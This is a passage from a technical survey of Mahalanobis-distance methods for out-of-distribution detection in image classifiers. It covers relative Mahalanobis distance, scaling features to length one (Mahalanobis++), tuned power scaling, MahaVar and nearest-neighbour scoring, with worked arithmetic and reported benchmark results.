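They also compared pooled and class-conditional fits with the two additions from 2018, input perturbation and a weighted sum over layers. When both fits were tuned on images from the OOD test set, their AUROC never differed by more than 0.8 points across 18 combinations of network, ID data and OOD data. When they were tuned on SVHN and tested on another dataset, they differed more, and each did better in some cases. For a CIFAR-100 ResNet tested on the scene photographs of LSUN, the pooled fit scored 76.7% and the class-conditional fit 43.4%. For a CIFAR-10 DenseNet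 on the same photographs, the class-conditional fit scored 98.4% and the pooled fit 93.0%.

If the distance and the softmax output carry different information, combining them should help. Kamoi and Kobayashi tried this by adding the score from ODIN, the softmax-based detector, to the weighted sum. They again tuned on SVHN and tested on LSUN. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet, the combination raised the AUROC from 88.1% to 96.9%, while ODIN alone scored 81.1%. On CIFAR-100 the combination scored 56.4%, well below the pooled distance's 76.7%. Weights learned on one OOD dataset evidently don't always suit another, so these results support the explanation less strongly than the partial distances do.

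Factory inspection provides better support. In *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020) looked for defects in 15 categories of products and materials using EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, without retraining it. For each category they fitted one Gaussian to images of flawless items, which were not divided into classes. At the best layer this gave an AUROC of 96.7%, against 82.9% for Euclidean distance. Removing the lowest-variance directions, which together held 1% of the variance, lowered the AUROC to 93.4%, while keeping only those directions gave 96.1%. At the last layer before classification, removing them had a smaller effect, lowering the AUROC from 93.1% to 91.3%, and keeping only them gave 93.3%.

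Rippel and colleagues suggest the reason is that training only on flawless items would not lead a network to learn features that hardly vary among them. A network trained on ImageNet has already learned such features for other purposes, and a defect can change their values.

Two other papers report the same pattern. *SSD* (2021) studies networks trained without labels and notes that the highest-variance directions dominate straight-line distance but help least with detection. *MaRS* (2026) applies a Mahalanobis score to residuals on medical images, with microscope pictures of tumour tissue as ID data and a separate set of cell images as OOD data. The OOD deviations, measured relative to the ID variance, were on average 1.64 times larger in the directions holding the last 10% of the variance than in the rest.

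### When uninformative directions drown the signal

Ren and colleagues repeated the analysis on near OOD and found nearly the opposite. They trained a Wide ResNet, another convolutional network, on CIFAR-100 and compared CIFAR-100 test images with CIFAR-10 images, direction by direction. In the 120 directions with the most variance, the OOD images had clearly larger terms on average. In the other directions, the averages were about the same, but the terms still varied from image to image, so including them in the distance adds mostly noise.

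A simple example shows how much this can hurt detection. If 1,024 features are exactly Gaussian, ID distances average 1,024 with a standard deviation of about 45. Some OOD inputs might be ordinary in every direction but one, where they lie 6 standard deviations from the mean. Only about one ID input in 500 million would lie that far out in that direction. But the shift adds only $6^2 = 36$ to the total distance, which is less than one standard deviation of the ID distances. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs would accept roughly 80% of these OOD inputs, and the AUROC would be about 71%.

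By contrast, the full Mahalanobis distance can detect a faint difference spread over every direction. Suppose that an OOD input's squared deviations are on average 10% larger than normal in each of the 1,024 directions. The difference is too small to detect in any single direction, but together the directions add about 102 to the distance, more than two standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of about 94%. When $k$ independent directions each contribute a small excess, the signal grows in proportion to $k$ and the noise only in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$. The full distance is therefore good at detecting faint deviations in many directions and poor at detecting a strong deviation in a few.

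A simulation by Ren and colleagues fits this arithmetic. They drew two classes in 1,024 dimensions, with means of −1 and +1 in the first feature, identical means in the other 1,023, and a standard deviation of 0.25 in every feature. The OOD inputs were centred on −3 and +3 in the first feature, 8 standard deviations beyond the nearest class. That shift should add 64 to the distance and give an AUROC of about 83%, and they measured 83.13%.

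One remedy is to keep only the informative directions. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the partial distance did best with the top 76 directions, at 79.7%, compared with about 75% for the full distance. Excluding the top directions made detection worse. But Ren and colleagues found 76 by trying every possible cutoff on the OOD test images, which an operator can't do.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

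Their own remedy, relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD), has nothing to tune. It fits the usual class Gaussians with a tied covariance $\Sigma$, and also a pooled Gaussian with the overall mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$. The score is the distance to the nearest class minus the distance to the pooled Gaussian:

$$\mathrm{RMD}(h) = \min_c M_c(h) - M_0(h), \qquad M_0(h) = (h-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(h-\mu_0)$$

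A high score means that the input fits every class badly compared with how well it fits the data as a whole. Written with densities, this is a likelihood ratio. Taking the logarithm of each Gaussian density and subtracting gives

$$\log\frac{p_c(h)}{p_0(h)} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(M_c(h)-M_0(h)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{\det\Sigma_0}{\det\Sigma}$$

The last term is the same for every input and, because the classes share a covariance matrix, for every class. Sorting inputs by increasing RMD therefore gives the same order as sorting them by decreasing maximum log-likelihood ratio between a class Gaussian and the pooled Gaussian.

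The subtraction removes noise because the two covariance matrices are closely related. The total covariance is the within-class covariance plus the covariance of the class means:

$$\Sigma_0 = \Sigma + B, \qquad B = \sum_c \frac{N_c}{N}(\mu_c-\mu_0)(\mu_c-\mu_0)^\top$$

If all the class means have the same projection onto an eigenvector $v_i$ of $\Sigma$, then $Bv_i = 0$, so $v_i$ is also an eigenvector of $\Sigma_0$ with the same eigenvalue. The projections of $h-\mu_c$ and $h-\mu_0$ onto $v_i$ are also equal. Both distances therefore contain the same term for $v_i$, and the subtraction cancels it.

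In a direction where the class means differ, some of the term survives. Write $\lambda$ for the variance within classes along that direction and $b$ for the variance of the class means, and suppose for simplicity that $\Sigma$ and $B$ have the same eigenvectors. For an input that lies a long way $u$ outside all the classes, it hardly matters which mean the deviation starts from, so the contribution to RMD is roughly

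$$\frac{u^2}{\lambda} - \frac{u^2}{\lambda+b} = \frac{u^2}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{b}{\lambda+b}$$

RMD thus weights each direction by the share of its variance that lies between classes. The weight is close to 1 where the classes are well separated and 0 where they coincide. In the simulation, the first feature has $b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.0625$, which give it a weight of 0.94, and the other 1,023 features have a weight of zero apart from estimation error. ID inputs score around 0 and OOD inputs around 56. Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of 100%.

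Results on real networks were less clear. The table compares plain Mahalanobis distance (MD) with RMD on three kinds of near OOD. In the genomics test, the network classifies stretches of 250 DNA letters from ten groups of bacteria, and stretches from 60 other groups are OOD. In CLINC, a language model sorts requests by what the user wants, and requests that match none of its categories are OOD.

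| Network and task (ID against OOD) | MD | RMD | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 74.9% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 89.3% |
| Convolutional network, genomics | 53.1% | 69.0% | 66.5% |
| ViT, pretrained only, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 67.2% | 79.9% | – |
| ViT, fine-tuned, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 93.1% | 92.3% |
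| BERT, pretrained only, CLINC | 75.5% | 92.0% | – |
| BERT, fine-tuned, CLINC | 97.9% | 97.6% | 97.0% |

RMD improves on plain distance by a large margin in several rows, partly because plain distance did so badly there. On the three tasks with networks trained from scratch, plain distance did worse than softmax confidence, and RMD beat softmax confidence by only 0.4 to 2.5 points.

RMD was also more stable during training. Between steps 50,000 and 500,000, the genomics network's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, but the AUROC of plain distance fell from 66.2% to 53.1%. RMD's AUROC improved along with accuracy and then levelled off. The subtraction also helped when Ren and colleagues replaced the Gaussians with normalising flows, which are more flexible learned density models, raising the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 76.1% to 78.3%.

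With the fine-tuned vision transformer (ViT), plain distance outperformed RMD, 94.4% to 93.1%. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning on labelled ID data makes most features discriminative, which would leave little noise for RMD to remove.

*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) supports the point about fine-tuning with a much larger comparison. It tested both scores on 22 image networks, with ImageNet-1K as the ID data and five OOD sets. For a ViT pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K, RMD cut the average miss rate at 95% acceptance from 53.2% to 39.8%. After the same model was fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, RMD raised the miss rate slightly, from 35.7% to 37.6%. Across the 17 networks with some training on ImageNet-1K labels, the average miss rate was nearly the same for plain distance (38.9%) and RMD (38.3%). Across the other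 five, RMD reduced it from 48.1% to 39.0%.

One of those five, DINOv2, learned its features from unlabelled images and did worse with RMD, missing 41.4% compared with 33.8% for plain distance. So RMD does not always help models that have not been fine-tuned.

### Reconciling the two accounts

Kamoi and Kobayashi's main test used far OOD on a ten-class network, while Ren and colleagues used near OOD, mostly on a hundred-class one. House numbers differ from photographs of animals and vehicles in background, colour and texture, which matter little for telling the classes apart. These differences plausibly spread over the many directions the classifier does not use. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images differ mainly in which objects they show, and the network represents differences between objects in the directions that separate its classes.

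The number of classes also matters, because the means of $C$ classes can differ in at most $C-1$ independent directions, which is nine for CIFAR-10 and 99 for CIFAR-100. Ren and colleagues found their signal in the top 120 directions and the best cutoff at 76, which is roughly consistent with this count. The directions that separate classes probably also have high variance within classes because, as Kamoi and Kobayashi argued, each class is stretched along its own line from the origin.

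If this is right, RMD misses outliers exactly where plain distance did well against SVHN. In the two-class example from the previous section, the class means are $(0,0)$ and $(4,0)$, and the within-class variances are 4 and 0.25. The pooled Gaussian has its mean at $(2,0)$ and variances of 8 and 0.25. For the strange input at $(0,2)$, the nearest-class distance is 16 and the pooled distance is 16.5, so RMD is −0.5. For an input exactly at the first class mean, the two distances are 0 and 0.5, so RMD is again −0.5. Plain distance separates these inputs easily, but RMD gives them the same score because the second feature has the same mean and variance in both classes.

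Whether OOD inputs are near or far is at best a rough guide to how RMD will do, although it would be expected to win on near OOD and lose on far OOD. In figures from Janiak and colleagues for 17 networks with ImageNet-1K training, RMD had the lower miss rate for 13 on NINCO, a near set, and for nine on Textures, a far set. It was better for only four on SSB-hard, the other near set, though many SSB-hard images contain objects from the training classes, which makes that comparison less clear. Defect detection doesn't fit the expected pattern either, since a scratched part looks very much like a flawless one, yet Rippel and colleagues found the signal in the low-variance directions.

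In *WDiscOOD*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) split ImageNet-1K features into a subspace that best separates the classes and a remainder in which the classes overlap, and tested each separately. They measured distance to the nearest class in the first and distance to the centre of all the data in the second. The class-separating part did better on iNaturalist and on two sets of scene photographs, SUN and Places, while the remainder did better on Textures, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O. Textures and iNaturalist both count as far OOD, so here too the best score depends on more than whether the data is near or far OOD.

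Adding the two distances worked better on average than either alone. On a ResNet-50, the combined score missed 49.9% of OOD images, compared with 53.2% for ordinary Mahalanobis distance and 53.7% for the remainder alone. On a ViT, the gain over Mahalanobis distance was smaller (26.4% against 27.2%). The sum needs a weight. Chen and colleagues used 5 for one network and 1 for the other, though they report that the combination beat both parts over a wide range of weights.

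The newest evidence complicates the case for low-variance directions. In *ReMaD*, Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026) tested image encoders from three CLIP-type models, which learn to match pictures with captions. They fitted class means and a tied covariance, then kept only the highest-variance directions, enough to cover 95% or 99% of the total variance. A rule based only on the ID data chose between the two levels. Mahalanobis distance restricted to these directions beat both the full Mahalanobis distance and straight-line distance in 22 of 24 comparisons across near and far OOD. With ImageNet-1K as ID data, the far-OOD AUROC for one model, MetaCLIP2, rose from 82.8% to 90.6%. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the near-OOD gains were all under one point.

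Bolluyt and Comaniciu argue that a general-purpose encoder has many features that a particular dataset barely uses, so their variances are close to zero and dividing by them magnifies noise. This seems to conflict with the results of Rippel and colleagues, who lost 3.3 points at their best layer when they dropped the last 1% of the variance. The difference may be partly due to the different tasks and partly to Rippel and colleagues' use of shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix and so keeps every variance away from zero. Low variance alone doesn't make a direction useful, and Janiak and colleagues found that the useful directions also vary from one network to another.

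### What a pooled fit saves and what it loses

A pooled Gaussian needs no labels and stores one mean instead of $C$. For SwinV2-B on ImageNet-1K, this cuts storage from 2.1 million numbers to about 1.05 million. Scoring takes one distance calculation per input. These advantages are modest for a trained classifier, because its own predictions could replace missing labels. They matter more for an encoder that has no classes, or for inspection tasks like the one Rippel and colleagues studied, where all the fitting data belong to one category.

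The pooled fit doesn't capture the gaps between classes. Suppose two equally common classes have means at 0 and 4 along one feature, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. An input at 2 is ten standard deviations from both means, so its squared distance to the nearest class is 100. But the pooled Gaussian has its mean at 2, so the squared distance there is 0, compared with about 1 at the centre of each class. Under the pooled fit, the most typical input is therefore one in the empty region midway between the classes.

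An unfamiliar animal whose features fall between those of known animals could land in such a gap. This may be why the pooled distance does worse than the class distance on near OOD. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, Ren and colleagues measured 52.9% for the pooled distance and 74.9% for the class distance. With CIFAR-10, the figures were 83.8% and 88.5%. RMD would give the input at 2 a score of 100, so it does not have this weakness, but it needs labels.

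*SSD* offers a compromise for unlabelled data. It groups the features with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of a chosen number of centres, and scores an input by its distance to the nearest cluster. If the clusters match the real groups in the data, inputs that fall in the gaps between them are again treated as unfamiliar.

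## The case for rescaling features before the fit

Class, pooled and relative distances all use the features as the network computes them. Müller and Hein argue that this is the main weakness. In their view, fitting Gaussians with a tied covariance works well if the features are roughly Gaussian, but in many networks the feature vectors vary too much in length. They therefore divide every vector by its length before fitting.

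The main example is SwinV2-B, which classifies images well but detects unfamiliar ones poorly. It classifies 87.1% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 84.5% for ViT-augreg, a vision transformer trained with a carefully tuned mix of augmentation and regularisation. With Mahalanobis distance, however, SwinV2-B missed 58.2% of the unfamiliar images in NINCO, while ViT-augreg missed 31.3%.

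### How long a Gaussian feature vector should be

If the features of a class are Gaussian, their squared length has a known mean and variance. With $\lambda_i$ as before and $\mu_i$ for the component of the class mean along eigenvector $i$,

$$\mathbb{E}\|h\|^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d}(\lambda_i + \mu_i^2), \qquad \mathrm{Var}\,\|h\|^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d}(2\lambda_i^2 + 4\mu_i^2\lambda_i)$$

With many directions of similar variance, the standard deviation of the squared length is small compared with its average. For example, with 1,024 directions of variance 1 and a class mean of length 32, the squared length averages 2,048 with a standard deviation of 78, so about 95% of the feature vectors have a length within 4% of 45.

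The lengths of Gaussian samples vary more when a few directions hold most of the variance, so a fair test has to use the fitted covariance. Müller and Hein drew simulated features from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B and compared their lengths with the real ones. The simulated lengths varied little, while the real ones had heavy tails within classes and averages that differed much more between classes. In ViT-augreg, the real lengths were roughly what the fit predicts.

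Even modest variation in length can make detection much worse. In the previous section, OOD inputs with squared deviations 10% larger than normal in each of 1,024 directions gave an AUROC of about 94%. If each input's whole deviation from its class mean is also multiplied by a random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, the standard deviation of the ID distances rises from 45 to about 210, and the AUROC falls to about 63%. Each feature on its own would still look almost exactly Gaussian, but the factor moves all 1,024 terms up or down together, so its effect does not average out.

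### Tails and class variances

Müller and Hein also checked individual directions with quantile plots. They subtracted the class mean from each training image's features, took the values along one direction and divided them by their standard deviation. The plots compare the sorted values with those expected at the same ranks in a standard normal distribution, so Gaussian data fall along a straight diagonal. For SwinV2-B and DeiT3-B, another vision transformer, the extreme values were much further from zero than a Gaussian would predict in all three directions plotted. The values for ViT-augreg stayed close to the diagonal.

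Testing the tied covariance requires a comparison between each class's own covariance $\Sigma_c$ and the shared $\Sigma$. Müller and Hein used the matrix

$$A_c = \Sigma^{-1/2}(\Sigma_c - \Sigma)\,\Sigma^{-1/2}$$

For a unit vector $u$, the number $u^\top A_c u$ is the relative difference between the class's variance and the shared variance in one direction. A value of 0.5 means that the class varies 50% more than the shared covariance implies. The average of its square over all directions is

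$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[(u^\top A_c u)^2\big] = \frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(A_c^2) + \mathrm{tr}(A_c)^2}{d(d+2)}$$

Averaging this over the classes gives a deviation score, which is 0 if all classes have the same covariance. It was 0.26 for SwinV2-B, 0.24 for DeiT3-B and 0.05 for ViT-augreg. The square roots give typical relative differences of 51%, 49% and 22%. If the classes did share a covariance, sampling error with about 1,300 Gaussian training examples per class would give a score of only about 0.002, so even ViT-augreg does not satisfy the assumption exactly.

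Scaling the features to length one lowered the score to 0.12 for SwinV2-B and 0.15 for DeiT3-B, and left it at 0.05 for ViT-augreg. It also brought the features of SwinV2-B and DeiT3-B closer to the diagonal in quantile plots.

Across networks, however, the deviation score predicts detection poorly. ConvNeXtV2-B, a convolutional network, had a score of 0.23 before scaling but missed only 30.3% of NINCO images, slightly fewer than ViT-augreg. A ViT-B trained with a different recipe had a score of 0.12 and missed 56.2%. So unequal class variances can't fully explain poor detection.

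### Why short features look familiar

In SwinV2-B, inputs with short feature vectors tended to get small Mahalanobis distances whether they were ID or OOD. Müller and Hein tested this by multiplying the features of the OOD images, from NINCO, by a constant while leaving the ImageNet features unchanged. The detector flagged every NINCO image as OOD when they doubled the features and accepted every one as ID when they halved them. It still accepted them all when the constant was zero, which gives every image the same zero feature vector.

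The zero vector can be closer to a class mean than the average ID input is, even though it is not a typical member of any class. On SwinV2-B's fitting data, the squared distance from an input to its own class mean averages 1,024. The zero vector differs from a class mean only by the mean itself, so its squared distance can be smaller.

Multiplying a feature vector by $\alpha$ gives

$$M_c(\alpha h) = \alpha^2\, h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h \;-\; 2\alpha\, h^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c \;+\; \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

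Suppose that $\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c = 625$ for every class, and that an OOD input has $h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h = 1{,}500$ and $\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}h = 0$ for every class. Its distance is $1{,}500 + 625 = 2{,}125$, so a threshold of 1,100 flags it. If $h$ were half as long, the distance would be $375 + 625 = 1{,}000$, and the detector would accept the input.

Images with little variation, such as a plain black square, often produce weak activations and therefore short feature vectors. This helps explain why detectors can miss synthetic images that should be easy to detect, as Bitterwolf and colleagues found in 2023 using 17 kinds of such images. Müller and Hein counted a test as failed if the detector missed at least 10% of the images, and SwinV2-B with plain Mahalanobis distance failed 10 of the 17. The natural photographs in NINCO tend to have longer feature vectors than ImageNet pictures,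 so flagging short ones would not solve the problem.

### Mahalanobis++

The method replaces each feature vector with

$$\hat h = \frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

and then fits the class means and tied covariance to the scaled vectors. It scales each new input in the same way before measuring its distance. Nothing needs tuning, and the extra computation is negligible. The scaled vectors all lie on a sphere, so they cannot be exactly Gaussian, but in a thousand dimensions this can be a small departure because a Gaussian vector's length may hardly vary anyway.

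Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet classifiers on five OOD sets: NINCO, SSB-hard, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. The table shows miss rates at 95% acceptance before and after scaling. "21K" marks networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and ViT-augreg2 is a second version of ViT-augreg, fine-tuned differently.

| Network | Five-set average | NINCO |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B (21K) | 41.6% → 26.7% | 58.2% → 31.3% |
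| ConvNeXtV2-L (21K) | 27.8% → 18.8% | 34.6% → 18.4% |
| DeiT3-B (21K) | 39.8% → 32.5% | 52.5% → 38.8% |
| ViT-augreg2 (21K) | 54.2% → 38.2% | 69.8% → 45.9% |
| ViT-augreg (21K) | 25.7% → 28.3% | 31.3% → 35.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 49.5% → 52.0% | 69.9% → 61.0% |
| Average of all 44 | 42.5% → 34.9% | 53.8% → 42.9% |

Scaling lowered the five-set average miss rate for 41 of the 44 networks, and ConvNeXtV2-L's 18.4% was the best NINCO result of any method in the study. The average improvement was 7.6 points, or about 6.6 without one ResNet-50 that went from 95.5% to 44.5%. That network was trained with a contrastive loss, which implicitly normalises features. On smaller images, scaling cut the average miss rate on CIFAR-100 from 52.5% to 44.1% across eight networks.

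Scaling the features to length one helped relative Mahalanobis distance less, lowering its average from 41.8% to 38.9%, so it is no longer better than the ordinary class distance.

On NINCO, the improvement depended on both the scaling and the covariance fit. A cosine score removes the effect of feature length without using covariance, because it depends only on the angle between an input's features and a vector for each class. Averaged over the 44 networks, it missed 53.1% of NINCO images, about the same as plain Mahalanobis distance (53.8%) and ten points more than Mahalanobis++.

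Scaling also spread the false alarms over more classes. With SwinV2-B and a threshold that accepts 95% of ID test images, the flagged images came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before scaling and 728 after. Even if every image had the same 5% chance of being flagged, about 77 classes would have no false alarms, because ImageNet has 50 validation images per class. The realistic target is therefore about 923 classes, rather than the 1,000 that Müller and Hein take as the ideal. Some classes may also contain more unusual pictures than others, which would lower the target further.

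Scaling also reduced failures on synthetic images, but did not eliminate them in every network. SwinV2-B went from 10 failed tests to none, and a vision transformer pretrained with CLIP went from 14 to none. Of the 39 networks in the full results, 19 passed all 17 tests after scaling. A ConvNeXt-B trained only on ImageNet-1K failed 16 tests before scaling and 15 after, so short feature vectors cannot explain all of these failures.

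Scaling made three networks worse on average. Two were the base and large versions of ViT-augreg. Their feature lengths already varied little, so scaling had little to correct and may have discarded useful information. The third was the ordinary ResNet-50. Scaling helped it on near OOD but raised its average miss rate on the three far-OOD sets from 32.2% to 43.0%.

### How training changes the features

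ViT-augreg and ViT-augreg2 have the same architecture and were fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K from the same pretrained weights, but with different learning rates and augmentations. ViT-augreg2 is slightly more accurate (85.1% against 84.5%), but with plain Mahalanobis distance it missed more than twice as many OOD images. Its feature lengths also varied much more. Fine-tuning details that hardly affect accuracy can therefore determine whether the plain detector works. Rescaling the features narrowed the gap in missed OOD images from 28.5 points to 9.9.

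Pretraining data had a larger effect than scaling in some cases. With a ConvNeXt-B trained only on ImageNet-1K, plain distance missed 54.2% of out-of-distribution inputs, and scaling the features reduced this to 44.6%. With ImageNet-21K pretraining, the figures were 33.6% and 24.3%.

Janiak and colleagues found that EVA02, a vision transformer, missed 53.4% of OOD inputs with plain distance before any fine-tuning, 37.6% after fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K and 56.5% after fine-tuning on ImageNet-21K. This suggests that a network should learn the classes it will later treat as ID. But BEiTv2, a similar network, showed the opposite order with features scaled to length one, missing 29.8% after fine-tuning on ImageNet-21K and 37.6% after fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K.

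### Choosing how much to rescale

If some networks need scaling and others are better without it, an adjustable amount might suit both. Janiak and colleagues divide each feature vector by a power of its length:

$$\phi_\beta(h) = \frac{h}{\|h\|^{\beta}}$$

The new length is $\|h\|^{1-\beta}$. Setting $\beta = 0$ leaves the features unchanged, and $\beta = 1$ gives Mahalanobis++. Values in between shrink the differences in length, negative values increase them, and values above 1 reverse the vectors' order by length. The best $\beta$ varied widely between networks and OOD sets.

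An operator has no OOD images from which to choose $\beta$, so Janiak and colleagues base the choice on two properties of ID features. The first is local intrinsic dimension, which describes how many directions the data spread into around a given point. If $r_j$ is the distance to the $j$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate is

$$m = -\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right]^{-1}$$

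averaged over points, with $k = 50$. For points spread evenly over a flat sheet it would be close to 2, however many features the vectors have. The other property is the spectral slope $s$, found by sorting the eigenvalues of the within-class covariance from largest to smallest and fitting a straight line to their logarithms. A steep slope means that a small share of the directions holds most of the variance.

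The procedure computes the product $P(\beta) = m\,|s|$ for values of $\beta$ between −2 and 2, using held-out training images. The curve usually has a hump and sometimes a valley. The procedure then picks the interior $\beta$ where $P(\beta)$ is furthest from the average of its two end values, normally the top of the hump or the bottom of the valley.

The reasoning behind this rule is weaker than its results. Across networks with unscaled features, a lower product goes with better detection, but within a single network the rule usually picks the $\beta$ with the highest product. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern across networks need not hold within one. They relate the product to how much ID scores vary, but their three-part formula for that variation correlates only moderately with it within networks (median rank correlation 0.54).

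On 12 transformers, the miss rate averaged over the same five OOD sets was 37.2% with plain distance, 36.0% with length-one features and 35.3% with the chosen $\beta$. Most of the 0.7-point gain over length one came from the base and large versions of ViT-augreg, where the chosen $\beta$ gave almost exactly the same results as plain distance. On the other ten networks, the chosen $\beta$ beat length one by only about 0.2 points on average. Across a wider set of 21 networks, the three averages were 40.4%, 37.6% and 37.2%. The chosen $\beta$ beat length one on 13 of them, tied on two and did worse on six.

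The rule therefore seems most useful for avoiding scaling when a network doesn't need it. For most networks, scaling the features to length one works nearly as well and is much simpler.

### Why the two studies report such different gains

Scaling features to length one cut the miss rate by 7.6 points in the study of 44 networks but by only 1.2 points in the study of 12. Much of the difference comes from the choice of networks. The 12 are all transformers, and they include the base and large ViT-augreg models, on which scaling hurts detection. The smaller study also has no SwinV2, ConvNeXt or ResNet models, some of which gained most in the larger study.

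Seven of the 12 networks appear in both studies with the same published weights. On these seven, the average fell from 32.6% to 28.8% in Müller and Hein's results and from 35.3% to 34.2% in those of Janiak and colleagues. Müller and Hein's 7.6-point gain thus shrinks to 3.8 points on the shared networks, so the choice of networks explains roughly half of it. That choice cannot explain why Janiak and colleagues found a gain of only 1.1 points with the same weights.

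The two groups probably prepared the images or extracted the features differently, since Janiak and colleagues report lower classification accuracy for all seven shared networks. For EVA02-B, they report 82.2% against 88.7%. A single network also has a large influence on such a small sample. For a base-size CLIP transformer, plain distance missed 43.2% of out-of-distribution inputs in one study and 33.5% in the other, but after scaling the figures were 28.1% and 27.8%. The same weights can give different results, so it makes sense to measure the feature lengths that the actual pipeline produces.

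### What rescaling leaves unchanged

Janiak and colleagues also examined which directions distinguish OOD images from ID images. For each eigenvector of the covariance, they measured how much larger its term in the Mahalanobis sum was, on average, for OOD images than for ID images. They then recomputed the miss rate using only the highest-variance directions, and again using only the lowest-variance ones.

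A large average difference did not always mean good detection. BEiTv2 fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K had larger differences in many directions than the version fine-tuned on ImageNet-21K, but it detected OOD images no better in this test. Some networks came close to their best miss rate using a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of the directions. A ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K but not fine-tuned got its best results mainly from low-variance directions.

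A simple factorisation helps explain why no fixed scaling suits every network. If $\delta$ is an input's deviation from its class mean, and $p_i$ is the share of its squared length that lies along eigenvector $i$, then

$$M = \|\delta\|^2 \sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{p_i}{\lambda_i}$$

The first factor is the size of the deviation, and the second, the sum, depends on its direction. Scaling the features directly evens out only their lengths. Janiak and colleagues found that both factors varied substantially among ID inputs, but when one was larger the other was usually smaller, so they partly cancelled. Making the sizes more equal can therefore remove this useful cancellation as well as noise.

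### Neural collapse and the distances to other classes

The differences between networks may also come from how tightly training packs each class's features together. In neural collapse, which appears late in training, the features of each class shrink towards their mean and the class means become equally distant from one another. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) uses this pattern to improve on Mahalanobis++.

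If collapse were complete, an ID input would sit exactly on its own class mean, at the same straight-line distance $K$ from each of the other $C-1$ means. Its squared distances would be one zero and $C-1$ copies of $K^2$, with variance

$$\frac{(C-1)K^4}{C^2}$$

An OOD input about equally far from every class would have a variance near zero. Kim and Yoon found that real ID inputs do tend to have a higher variance across classes than OOD inputs, although their networks had not fully collapsed. Their suspicion score subtracts a multiple of this variance from the distance to the nearest class:

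$$\min_c M_c(\hat h) \;-\; \alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c\big[M_c(\hat h)\big]$$

The shared term $\hat h^\top\Sigma^{-1}\hat h$ again cancels, so if the classes are equally common, the variance depends only on the logits of the linear classifier implied by the fit. MahaVar in effect combines a distance with a measure of how much higher that classifier scores some classes than others.

| ID dataset | Plain distance | Length one | MahaVar |
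|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 66.5% | 49.6% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.7% | 70.3% | 68.0% |
| ImageNet-1K | 62.9% | 47.4% | 44.7% |

These are average miss rates for one ResNet-18 on each CIFAR dataset and for three networks on ImageNet. Scaling accounts for most of the improvement. On ImageNet, the variance term raised AUROC by about 1.2 points for ResNet-50 and Swin-B but by only 0.3 points for ViT-B. Kim and Yoon attribute the smaller gain to ViT-B having 768 features, which is too few to place 1,000 class means at equal distances from one another.

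In their ImageNet results, the covariance helped less than it did in the cosine comparison. With features scaled to length one, Euclidean distance reached an average AUROC of 87.39% and Mahalanobis distance 87.75%. The two comparisons use different networks, OOD sets and measures, so the value of the covariance after scaling probably depends on the case.

Unlike Mahalanobis++, MahaVar has a parameter to tune, $\alpha$. Kim and Yoon chose it using validation data that included OOD images from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the test datasets. On ResNet-50, a version that uses a ratio and needs no $\alpha$ missed slightly fewer OOD images than the tuned version (40.0% against 41.3%), so the benefit there does not depend on tuning.

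Tighter feature clusters do not necessarily improve detection. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without an extra loss that pulls features towards their class means. The extra loss improved classification but lowered the average OOD AUROC from 94.8% to 93.7%. This is weak evidence about post-hoc Gaussian detectors, because the difference is small and Ray's system also trains a final scoring network on images of house numbers from one of the datasets used to test it.

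## The case for dropping the Gaussian assumption

Scaling features to length one makes them fit a Gaussian better, but a detector could also avoid assuming that the features follow any particular distribution. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a standard test of multivariate normality on each class's features, and the features failed at the 5% level. They instead proposed measuring how close an input lies to the training examples themselves.

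The failed test is weak evidence, because with thousands of examples per class it can reject features whose departure from a Gaussian is too small to matter. A better argument is that a class Gaussian cannot represent a gap inside a class, just as the pooled Gaussian cannot represent the gaps between classes. Suppose a class of buses includes both exteriors and interiors, whose features form two tight clusters of equal size. An input midway between them lies at the class mean, so it gets the smallest possible distance even though no training example is near it. Separate class means don't help, since both clusters have the same label. A detector that measures distance to the nearest training examples would flag the input.

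### Distance to the k-th nearest example

The method of Sun and colleagues needs no class labels. It stores the features of the training images, each scaled to length one. It then scales a new input's features the same way and uses the straight-line distance $r_k$ to the $k$-th nearest stored vector as the score.

This is a density estimate in disguise. A ball of radius $r_k$ around the input contains $k$ of the $N$ stored examples, so the density there is roughly

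$$\hat p(h) = \frac{k-1}{N\,V(r_k)}$$

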